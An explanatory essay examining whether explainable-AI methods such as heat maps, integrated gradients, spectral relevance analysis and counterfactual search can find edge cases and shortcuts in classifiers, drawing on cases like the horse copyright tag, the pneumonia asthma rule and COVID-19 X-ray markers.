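# Using explainable AI to find edge cases and predict the effects of AI decisions

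## What the proposal claims and the ideas needed to test it

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that develops methods for explaining how or why an AI system produces its outputs. Some methods involve changing a system's inputs and recording its outputs. Others involve inspecting the numbers the system computes along the way. The field grew because developers increasingly build systems that derive their own rules from data, and they often cannot say why such a system gave a particular answer. Many uses of XAI explain past decisions, for example to tell a bank customer why a loan application failed or a court why a car did not brake. It is less obvious that people can use the same methods to predict what a system will do in a situation nobody has tried.

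Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, suggested that they can, or at least that they might. Their chapter is mostly about law. Courts and regulators usually get explanations as stories, the way a doctor recounts how she reached a diagnosis, and the authors argue that AI systems cannot yet explain themselves like this. (They call such stories "Asimov explanations", after Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose conduct human logic can always explain.) But in a passage on what XAI tools can offer instead, they suggest that the tools might give a regulator more assurance about a machine than anyone can get about a human decision-maker. One sentence there holds three claims:

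- XAI might find the edge cases in which a system would act unexpectedly.
- It might expose where there is a risk of unforeseeable consequences.
- It might let people predict the likely effects of a decision.

A single "might" qualifies all three claims. The authors hedge the claim about effects further, introducing it with "perhaps even" and referring only to "likely" effects. They give no experiment or particular method for any of the three, so the sentence amounts to a conjecture. I examine the claims separately because they need quite different evidence.

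Finding an edge case means producing an input, or at least describing a kind of input, on which the system misbehaves. Anyone can check the result by running the system on such an input. Exposing a risk is less specific. The tool flags certain conditions as ones where the system behaves unreliably, without naming the failure, and testers can check whether the system fails more often under those conditions than elsewhere. A prediction of effects concerns what happens in the world after the system has acted, so running the system in a laboratory is not enough to test it. Predicting the effect of a decision that the system has not yet made also requires predicting the decision first, a step the proposal leaves out.

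### Knowing the inputs and knowing the consequences

According to Reed and colleagues, what XAI can contribute depends on how well people understand the inputs a system might receive and the effects its outputs might have in the outside world. They treat medical imaging as an easy case for inputs because the range of possible images is known and doctors already know what to look for. A doctor can therefore check whether the parts of an X-ray that led the system to report cancer are the parts she would have used to make her own diagnosis.

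An autonomous vehicle is a harder case. Developers preparing one for Canadian roads will train it to recognise moose and bears, but they will probably not think of peacocks, though one of the authors once met one on an English country lane. The authors concede that even a good explanation of how the vehicle treats a moose leaves people guessing how it would treat a peacock. This is a large concession because the peacock is the kind of edge case the proposal is meant to find.

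Knowing how a system works might improve guesses about how it will handle an unfamiliar animal. Volvo's detection software could recognise moose but had trouble with kangaroos, according to ITS International's 2017 news report *kangaroos confusing autonomous vehicles*. The software judged distance using the ground as its reference point, so a kangaroo appeared further away in mid-hop than it was, and then closer when it landed. Someone who knew about the reference point could have predicted the failure before any test in Australia. This is about the best case for the proposal, because an explanation of how the system handles a familiar animal also applies to an unfamiliar one. However, Volvo's engineers presumably knew how their software measured distance, and predicting the failure still required someone to think of an animal that hops.

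The consequences of a system's decisions raise a separate problem. Reed and colleagues point out that the range of possible decisions is known in advance, but their consequences may be unknown or even unknowable. For example, a machine that kills weeds in a field may receive ordinary inputs and identify every weed correctly, yet the crop could suffer if the weeds were supplying the soil with a nutrient. Studying how the machine tells a weed from a seedling would not reveal this. Two of the three authors, Grieman and Early (2023), later used the distinction between inputs and outputs to sort AI systems by risk, and combined this scheme with XAI in *A Risk-based Approach to AI Regulation*.

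### From input to effect

Many of these systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Each layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by adjustable weights and passes on the results. Developers supply training data, usually examples paired with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to those answers. The numbers that the network computes internally while processing an input are its activations. The output is often a set of probabilities. For example, given a picture of a moose, a network for recognising animals might assign "moose" the highest probability.

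An AI system processes an input to produce an output, which then has an effect in the world. Reed and colleagues give a hypothetical example, loosely modelled on the crash of an Uber autonomous vehicle in Arizona in March 2018. The car receives laser and sonar signals and processes the laser data first. From the outline alone, it classifies an object in the road as a plastic bag, with a probability of 0.82, and does not slow down. The sonar data, weighted 0.6 against 0.4 for the laser data, then changes the classification to a person, with a probability of 0.91, and the car brakes too late. An explanation of the system covers everything up to the braking, and the collision then follows from the car's speed and stopping distance.

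Different kinds of explanation describe different parts of this chain. A feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and for an image the scores often form a heat map. A counterfactual input is a changed version of an input, usually with the smallest change that alters the output. For a rejected loan application, it might be the same application with a slightly higher income, which the bank's system would have approved. Both describe the step from input to output for a single decision, and Reed and colleagues note that it is hard to generalise from such cases to how the whole system works. They also note that if a tiny change to an input produces a major change in the output, the system may be unreliable on new inputs, which bears directly on edge cases.

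Methods that read activations describe the internal processing. In face recognition, they might show that one layer responds to eyes and noses and the next to the edges of the face. Other methods approximate the whole system's outputs with a simpler model, such as a list of IF–THEN rules or an equation. The chapter lists seven families of technique, all of which describe the system but not how its outputs lead to downstream effects (the changes in the world that follow from an output). A person has to add knowledge of the surroundings to describe those effects, unless the system itself computes some expectation of what its actions will bring about.

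An explanation can also be wrong about the cases it covers. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. It differs from plausibility and from simulatability, which is how well someone given an explanation can predict the system's outputs on other inputs. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the best account XAI can offer of a system's "reasoning" is a best guess, which may hold for some types of case and fail for others.

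The obvious alternative is black-box testing, in which testers try a system only through its inputs and outputs. This can miss most kinds of unsafe surprise when there are many kinds and each is rare. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, illustrated the problem in a set of slides (Koopman, 2018). He imagined a vehicle that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, the test will reveal each kind about ten times, and engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, the overall rate of surprises is the same, but the test reveals only 1% of the kinds. Fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

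These numbers are invented, and nobody knows which world is closer to that of real vehicles. In the worse one, XAI would have to offer a way to find some of the remaining 99% without encountering them on the road. Some XAI methods, such as counterfactual inputs, need no more access to a system than a black-box tester has, so they can fairly be judged by whether they find more failures than plain testing for the same effort.

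### What counts as unexpected

Calling a decision unexpected means little unless someone has stated what they expected. Reed and colleagues mostly take the expectation from human practice. They suggest that a regulator might trust a system in new situations if its internal decision-making seems to fit well enough with how people decide in the same field. But they also note that AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, made radical moves in Go that looked strange to experts and later proved beneficial. A search for departures from human practice would therefore find good decisions as well as bad ones, and it would miss any mistake that people make too. Some failures can also be expected without XAI, such as a car struggling in the rain after training only on sunny days.

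A model can also produce the expected output in an unexpected way, which is harder to notice. For example, a classifier might separate tigers from polar bears almost perfectly by checking whether the background is grass or snow. A cue like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, is called a shortcut. The outputs don't reveal the shortcut until someone tests the classifier on an image that breaks the pattern, such as a tiger in snow.

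How useful an explanation is depends partly on what a person expected, which people often leave unspoken. In *That's (not) the output I expected!* (2021), Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill showed 181 participants a text classifier's outputs along with explanations. When the output matched a participant's expectation, an explanation of why the system had chosen that category was appropriate. When it did not match, neither that kind of explanation nor one contrasting the chosen category with another seemed appropriate. In their later work, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, most participants wanted no explanation for outputs they had expected. The explanations therefore worked best where people had least use for them, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes they will be most helpful with surprising outputs. However, these participants were users judging a text classifier,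 and engineers looking for faults may well want something else.

Engineers also identify unfamiliar inputs by comparing them with the training data. Inputs that resemble the data are called in-distribution, and the rest are out-of-distribution. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, pictures training data from roads as two clusters of points, one for dry days and one for wet. A damp road after rain falls between the clusters, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road falls far outside both, and the system has no basis for a response. Some edge cases involve strange objects, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, an example that Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026). Others involve only ordinary things. Koopman describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop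 sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. The training data will contain many people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not this combination.

Definitions of "edge case" differ. The standards body BSI, in *Edge case* (2022), confines the term to a rare but plausible value of a single parameter in a scenario, and calls a combination of such values a "corner case". Koopman counts anything the training data under-represents as an edge case, however common people find it, and takes any mistake by a vehicle without an equipment defect to show that it has met one. This definition suits safety engineers, who have to deal with a mistake whether or not anyone expected it. It is less useful for evaluating XAI, because if every error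 counts as an edge case, finding edge cases is the same as finding errors. It is more workable to define an edge case as a rare or untested input or situation in which a system departs from the behaviour its developers or users expect.

### Checking a model and reassuring its users

Some practitioners already worked roughly this way before the 2021 proposal. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, in fields including banking, healthcare and transport. Model builders commonly drew up test cases in which a model should behave a particular way, typically with help from people who knew the field. This amounts to stating an expectation in advance. They also looked for edge cases, meaning cases where the model was particularly uncertain or might behave unexpectedly.

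The practitioners had mixed experiences with XAI tools. Many had tried LIME and SHAP, two popular feature attribution methods, and were generally uneasy about them. One data scientist in finance called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed with the random seed, and thought SHAP was more consistent but still only an estimate. Hong and colleagues also found that methods existed for spotting mistakes and edge cases, but that recognising an irrelevant correlation could take a subject expert. A physician working on a model of patient mortality cared less about overall accuracy than about preventing "catastrophic misclassification", such as a failure to treat a critically ill patient. Deciding which errors are catastrophic takes medical knowledge. The interviews predate today's large language models, and they record what practitioners did and wanted but not how many edge cases anyone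 found.

The requirements for an explanation also depend on who will use it. In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) divide the field into two cultures, named after the red and blue teams of computer security. RED XAI serves developers and researchers who want to explore a model and find its bugs, mostly during training. Its explanations must be faithful, but they can be as complicated as an expert can handle. BLUE XAI serves customers and patients who receive a decision and need a simple explanation to help them decide whether to trust or challenge it. Biecek and Samek think the field has neglected RED XAI, partly because reviewers keep asking for user studies even of tools that ordinary users will never see.

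The 2021 proposal has both kinds of aim. Finding edge cases is RED work, while the reassurance it is intended to give regulators is closer to BLUE. The proposal's X-ray example shows how the two aims can conflict. It is reassuring when the highlighted regions match the ones a doctor would pick. A mismatch may mean that the explanation is poor, or that it accurately shows a model working badly. Biecek and Samek warn against marking the method down in the second case, because developers want to see when a model is misbehaving.

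Telling those possibilities apart requires a test of whether an explanation is correct. *Position: XAI Needs Formal Notions of Explanation Correctness* (Haufe et al., 2024) argues that current methods lack one. It says that the methods don't address well-defined problems and aren't evaluated against objective criteria, which limits their use for validating models. An unfaithful explanation can still help if it leads a tester to an input on which the system fails, because the failure is real and the tester can fix it. It does more damage if it persuades the tester that nothing is wrong, because the testing may stop there.

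## Finding shortcuts by explaining ordinary decisions

A shortcut causes few errors on the data developers already have, so they are unlikely to find it by collecting errors. Explaining a correct output may work better. If the heat map for an ordinary picture of a tiger highlights the grass and not the animal, a tester can guess which pictures the model will get wrong and make one. Researchers have found real shortcuts this way, some of them in widely used datasets. It is much less clear that the approach works when the tester doesn't know what to look for.

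### From an attribution to a predicted failure

Suppose a horse classifier uses only two features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). It computes

score = 2 × (horse shape) + 3 × (copyright tag) − 2.5

and outputs "horse" if the score is positive. A picture of a horse with a copyright tag in the corner scores 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the classifier gets it right. A blank picture scores −2.5. Compared with the blank picture, the horse shape added 2 points and the tag added 3, and these contributions predict two failures. A tagged car should score 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which makes it a "horse", and an untagged horse should score 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which means the classifier misses it. The tester can work this out without having seen either picture.

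A real image classifier has thousands of pixels as inputs and no short formula to read, so researchers need a procedure for calculating the contributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed one called integrated gradients. It compares the input x with a baseline x′, which for images is often all black. It then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and measures the gradient at each point, meaning how fast the network's output F changes as each feature changes. The attribution to feature i is the average of its gradient along the line, multiplied by the total change in the feature:

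IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral can be approximated with 20 to 300 calls to the network. Taking the gradient only at the input takes less computation, but it can miss an important feature if the output has already levelled off there. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′). In the toy example the gradients are 2 and 3 everywhere, so the attributions are also 2 and 3, which add up to 5, the difference between 2.5 and −2.5.

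The predictions are exactly right here because the toy classifier only adds up its features. A second classifier, with score = (tag) + 4 × (shape) × (tag) − 2.5, also gives the tagged horse 2.5 and the blank picture −2.5. Along the line from one to the other, the gradient for the shape averages 2 and the gradient for the tag averages 3, so the attributions are the same as before. But this classifier gives a tagged car −1.5, which is correct. The same heat map can therefore come from a model that makes the predicted mistake or from one that doesn't. This also follows more generally from theorems on what attributions can predict.

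Attribution methods can also disagree with each other. Shapley values, the main alternative to integrated gradients, switch the features one by one from their baseline values to their actual values and average each feature's effect over every possible order. Sundararajan and his co-authors compare the two methods on a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective", but it matters for prediction. Someone who saw an attribution of zero for the second number might expect that resetting it to zero would do nothing, when the output would fall from 1 to 0.

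The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, cite counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and offer four new characterisations. All of these properties concern how a method should divide the credit for one output, so a method could have them and still be little help in predicting the next output.

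### The horse pictures

The toy example simplifies a real case. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 images. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector model, an older kind of classifier. Both recognised horses well. The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the model's output score. At each layer, it divides the score among the units in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a share.

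The neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's heat maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. The tags had probably attracted so little attention because few people look through a whole dataset of this size. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector model's decision weakened greatly and the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Both failures in the toy example therefore occurred in a real model.

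Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a network that played Atari Pinball better than people do. Its heat maps didn't highlight the flippers, because the network had learned to score endlessly by nudging the virtual table. The researchers expected the network to fail if a game update limited nudging.

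Reading heat maps one at a time takes too long for a large dataset, so the same researchers automated part of the work. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), has four main steps:

1. Compute an LRP heat map for each image of interest, for example every picture of a horse.
2. Shrink the heat maps to a common size.
3. Group similar heat maps with spectral clustering, which treats the maps as a network of more and less similar neighbours and looks for groups with weak links between them.
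4. Check the eigenvalues (a list of numbers the clustering produces) for large jumps, which indicate clearly separate groups, and show those groups to a person.

The person looks for groups that make no sense and tests them by editing images. For "horse", SpRAy found four groups. The model relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the tag in the remaining two, one with portrait pictures and one with landscape pictures.

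The result for aeroplanes is more impressive because the explanation method revealed a shortcut that nobody suspected. One group of the neural network's heat maps highlighted the padding, a border added to make pictures square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. But this is a single case, and nobody knows how many shortcuts the clustering missed. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also points out that SpRAy has no statistical test for whether a pattern holds across a dataset. The paper proposes dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by importance and testing whether the rankings differ between models.

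### Pneumonia and COVID-19

The best-known medical case comes from a mid-1990s research project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One system, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A system that used the rule to decide on admissions might have sent patients with asthma home.

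The project's neural networks were more accurate. On one dataset, the best network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The networks had presumably learned about asthma too. The researchers could have corrected that, but they decided not to use the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting.

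In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model adds up one risk term for each feature and ten terms for pairs of features, and a doctor can view each term as a graph. It reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and the less readable random forests (0.846). The asthma graph again showed lower risk, and an expert could fix it by deleting the term or redrawing the graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since such patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they believe the 1990s neural network had also learned about chest pain and heart disease,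 but nobody realised until it appeared in the readable model.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the asthma rule, because the patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so this is a strong case for explanations. It is weaker evidence for heat maps, because these graphs are the model itself and can hardly misrepresent it. Recognizing the problem also required someone who knew that asthma is dangerous in a pneumonia patient. The graphs suggest less dramatic edge cases too. 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, apparently because staff entered normal rates that way, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered a real value of 75, the model would be using a number that was absent from its training data.

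Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported that their systems could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took 408 COVID-positive images from a collection assembled from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. The network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to tell positive images from negative ones. It did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

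To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps with a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The researchers tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The swap raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered them for the positive image by 5.63. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the negative image's score by more than the markers did, and none lowered the positive image's score by more. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

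The test on Spanish X-rays had shown that something was wrong before the heat maps did. The markers were also an obvious suspect, because an earlier study had found a pneumonia model using text on X-rays. The explanations narrowed a general worry to particular cues that the researchers could test. Testing at other hospitals can also miss a shortcut if it works on their data too. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data as well, so some of the remaining performance may have come from the same shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the original performance reflected real signs of disease. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reported that they audited hundreds of versions of the model and found that the choice of architecture mattered much less than the data.

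People can also look for shortcuts in a dataset without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property of an image, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate COVID-positive from COVID-negative images, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method only works for properties that someone has thought of, but it can find shortcuts that a heat map would probably miss, such as sharpness, which has no particular location in an image.

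### Shortcuts in models that others build on

These older systems learned from labelled examples for a single task. Many developers now start from a foundation model, which has learned general features from a large amount of data without labels for that task, and train a small classifier on top. A shortcut in the foundation model can then affect every classifier built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts.

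They trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. Its overall accuracy was 88.6%, but among images from the mixed online collection it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 healthy patients (40%, though the sample is small). The researchers used a version of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, a large part of the similarity came from text annotations on both images. A tester would need to know which hospital or website each image came from to compare accuracy by source, but this analysis did not require that information.

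The general-purpose model CLIP also relied on text. It treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. When the researchers added the logo to every image in a truck classification task, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text brought accuracy on these images back up to 85.0%. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on people in pictures of fish. On pictures that all contained people, their accuracy dropped by 3.6 and 7.5 percentage points, compared with 2 points for an ordinary supervised model.

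Their factory example is closer to a real prediction. A simple fault detector compared each picture of a product with pictures of good ones. The explanations showed that its score depended partly on very fine detail, including in the background. This suggested that the detector would do worse without that detail, so the researchers switched to a better image-resizing method, which smooths it away. The detector then missed 26% of faulty products, up from 4%. Few engineers would expect better resizing to make a detector worse. Blurring the input images, so that the detector never used the fine detail, fixed most of the problem.

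Kauffmann and colleagues say they are the first to show that Clever Hans effects are widespread in unsupervised learning, though *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found them in every fault detector it examined. Most of the evidence still concerns images. A recent review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, lists shortcuts in other fields, including language models' use of patterns in prompts.

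### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Reported successes don't show how often explanations miss a shortcut, because they leave out the shortcuts that everyone missed. Estimating that rate requires planting shortcuts and checking whether people find them. Even so, some researchers now treat finding shortcuts as a solved problem. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) calls detection with attributions "well established" and describes removing the shortcuts as the open challenge. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise refers to repeated discoveries of non-obvious failures.

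Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with pictures of dogs. They trained flawed models to associate one class with a visual cue, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue changed more than 85% of its other answers to that class, and as normal if each cue changed less than 10%. They then compared heat maps on a scale of visual similarity, where identical images score 1 and random ones score close to 0.

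Four attribution methods did fairly well when the tag was in the picture and the tester knew about it. On the hand X-rays, their maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. All four did poorly on the blurred background. They also raised false alarms on tagged X-rays, where the maps for a *normal* model still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the ideal map for a flawed one. The heat maps therefore partly highlighted a tag that the model wasn't using. One possible reason is that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out and not on how informative it is for the task, as *Feature salience* (2026) concludes.

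To simulate an unknown shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps from flawed and normal models on images *without* the cue. They concluded that the maps would not alert a tester. This part of the study seems less convincing, because three of the four methods had similarity scores of only 0.35 to 0.39 on the hand X-rays. That is weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the flawed model's maps did look different. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compared flawed and sound models, and argued that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. In practice, though, a tester usually has no sound model for comparison. The simulation is also too strict in leaving out images with the cue. A developer who doesn't suspect the tags still has tagged images in the training data, and SpRAy found the aeroplane padding by going through images that contained it.

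The study's experiment with people avoids some of these problems. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants got a warning about possible shortcuts. The explanations were heat maps (SmoothGrad), scores for how much the model relied on concepts chosen in advance (TCAV), or the training images that had most influenced an output. These are the median ratings:

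| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the flawed model one point lower than people who saw no explanation, but they still didn't reject it. Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it, and TCAV can only test for a concept that somebody has already chosen. This counts against the idea that explanations will reveal surprises to whoever looks at them, although the participants were not specialists auditing a system over several weeks.

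Later successes with planted shortcuts don't show that attributions can find unknown ones, because the researchers already knew about the shortcuts. *Hide and Seek* (2026), for example, added a coloured block to a growing share of the training images, and its attributions closely tracked the model's increasing reliance on the block (correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets).

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

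In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for making many comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that XAI has the same problem. Many of its methods, including feature attribution, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In the paper's demonstration, a simple classifier used the activations of a randomised language model to partly predict whether film reviews were positive.

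The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and checking whether the real network's result stands out. This can take little computation, since 20 copies are enough for a conventional significance test, but it catches only the crudest errors. The paper argues that the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit a system equally well yet predict different results for new inputs, as happened with the two toy classifiers.

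They exempt exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them, which includes much of what a tester does with a heat map. If the heat map highlights a copyright tag, the tester can paste the tag onto a car and see whether the prediction changes. If the heat map was wrong, the tester loses only a few minutes. The same edit would have distinguished the two toy classifiers, which the attributions could not do.

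Sundararajan and colleagues warned that edits can also mislead, since a network's output may change simply because the altered image looks unlike anything in its training data. DeGrave and colleagues dealt with this by comparing their edits with swaps of random patches, which should look just as odd. Cues spread over the whole image, such as the patient's position or sex, are harder to test. For these, DeGrave and colleagues trained a second network to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. Its edits reliably changed the classifier's output, but they altered the lungs as well as the markers and borders, so the changed output alone wasn't enough to tell which alteration was responsible.

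## Building test inputs from what a model has learned

Lapuschkin and colleagues knew to paste a copyright tag onto a Ferrari because heat maps of existing horse pictures had highlighted the tag. A heat map can only highlight what is already in a picture, so it is little help if the thing that confuses a model never appears in the data. Researchers have therefore also used models to construct new inputs that the models will probably get wrong. This has produced some of the clearest cases of an explanation predicting a previously unseen failure. It has also produced many strange images that no camera would record, and whether those count as edge cases is debatable.

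### Changing an input until the output changes

Counterfactual search starts with an ordinary input and a target output, which a tester looking for failures would choose to be wrong. For a picture of a cracked weld, the target might be "no anomaly". A loss L measures how far the network's output f(z) is from the target y, and the tester repeats this step many times:

z ← z − η ∇L(f(z), y)

Here z is the input and η sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so subtracting it moves the output towards the target. Training uses the same kind of step to adjust a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Most versions also add a penalty for moving away from the original input, to keep the change small.

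The first toy horse classifier, with score = 2 × (horse shape) + 3 × (copyright tag) − 2.5, shows what can go wrong. Suppose each feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the search starts from a blank picture. Each step adds three units of tag for every two units of shape. The score reaches zero, where the answer changes to "horse", when the shape is about 0.38 and the tag about 0.58. This is the smallest change that works, measured in straight-line distance, but it describes a faint horse behind a half-faded tag. A search that can only add whole objects finds the more useful failure, a picture with a tag but no horse.

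With real photographs, an unrestricted search often produces an adversarial example, in which changes too small for people to notice alter the output. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) lists counterfactual analysis among the XAI techniques that help identify sources of risk, and mentions extensions that change concepts people can interpret. (ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is a British regulatory principle.) The paper's example is a network that looks for damage in radiographs of welds. In a test on 246 images, it classified two of the 64 cracked welds as undamaged. Under the paper's cost assumptions, repairing a crack costs £1,000 and missing one costs about £49,000 on average, so a tester should look for changes that turn "cracked" into "no anomaly" before trying the reverse.

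However, Di Francesco and colleagues define a model's risk by weighting the cost of each outcome by its probability, and a counterfactual search finds an input that would fool the network without showing how often such inputs will occur. In a case like a rejected loan application, the search also doesn't show whether anyone could make the change to the input in real life, because that depends on causes outside the model.

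### Sampling plausible inputs that get the wrong answer

Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-TrEx*, build plausibility into the search. The tester supplies a distribution p(x), which says how likely each input is, and a target confidence c, such as 100% confidence that a picture contains a sphere. If f(x) is the classifier's actual confidence, the method samples inputs in proportion to this weight:

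p(x) × exp(−(f(x) − c)² / 2σ²)

The first factor favours likely inputs, and the second favours inputs whose confidence is close to the target. With the experiments' setting of σ = 0.05 and a target of 100%, an input that gets 95% confidence keeps 61% of its weight, and one that gets 80% keeps only 0.03%. If the method required an exact match, nearly every input would have a weight of zero, so the search couldn't tell which inputs were closer to the target.

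For computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, the search works like this:

1. Start with a random scene.
2. Propose a small change, such as moving an object or changing its colour.
3. Keep the change if it increases the weight. If it reduces the weight, keep it with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one.
4. Repeat, in this case until there are 500 samples.

To find mistakes, the researchers removed one kind of object from the distribution. If no scene can contain a sphere, the classifier is wrong whenever it confidently detects one. One of the scenes they found contained only cylinders and cubes, but the classifier was 97.1% confident that it contained a sphere. A heat map highlighted a small red cylinder, and when the researchers removed it, the confidence fell to 0.1%.

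Booth and colleagues compared Bayes-TrEx with searching the standard test set. Among 15,000 test scenes, they found no more than 15 confident errors of any one kind. They found none in which the classifier confidently detected two cylinders that weren't there, whereas Bayes-TrEx generated such scenes. In a test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, they found 84 apparent confident errors, but 60 of these were correct classifications of mislabeled digits. The comparison on scenes is less impressive than it sounds, because that classifier was only about 60% accurate and its errors can't have been hard to find.

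The researchers also added cones, which were not in the classifier's training data, and it classified some of them as cubes with high confidence. This is a small version of the peacock problem, because the method could show how the classifier handles cones only after a person had thought of including them.

Another experiment did more to expose a risk than to find a particular edge case. It compared two digit classifiers, one of which had extra training to adapt it to a new style of digit. The adapted classifier was more accurate overall (71% against 61%), but less accurate on generated digits about which each classifier was highly confident (72% against 80%). The researchers labelled only 100 images for each classifier, but the result is a reason to be wary of the adapted classifier's high-confidence predictions.

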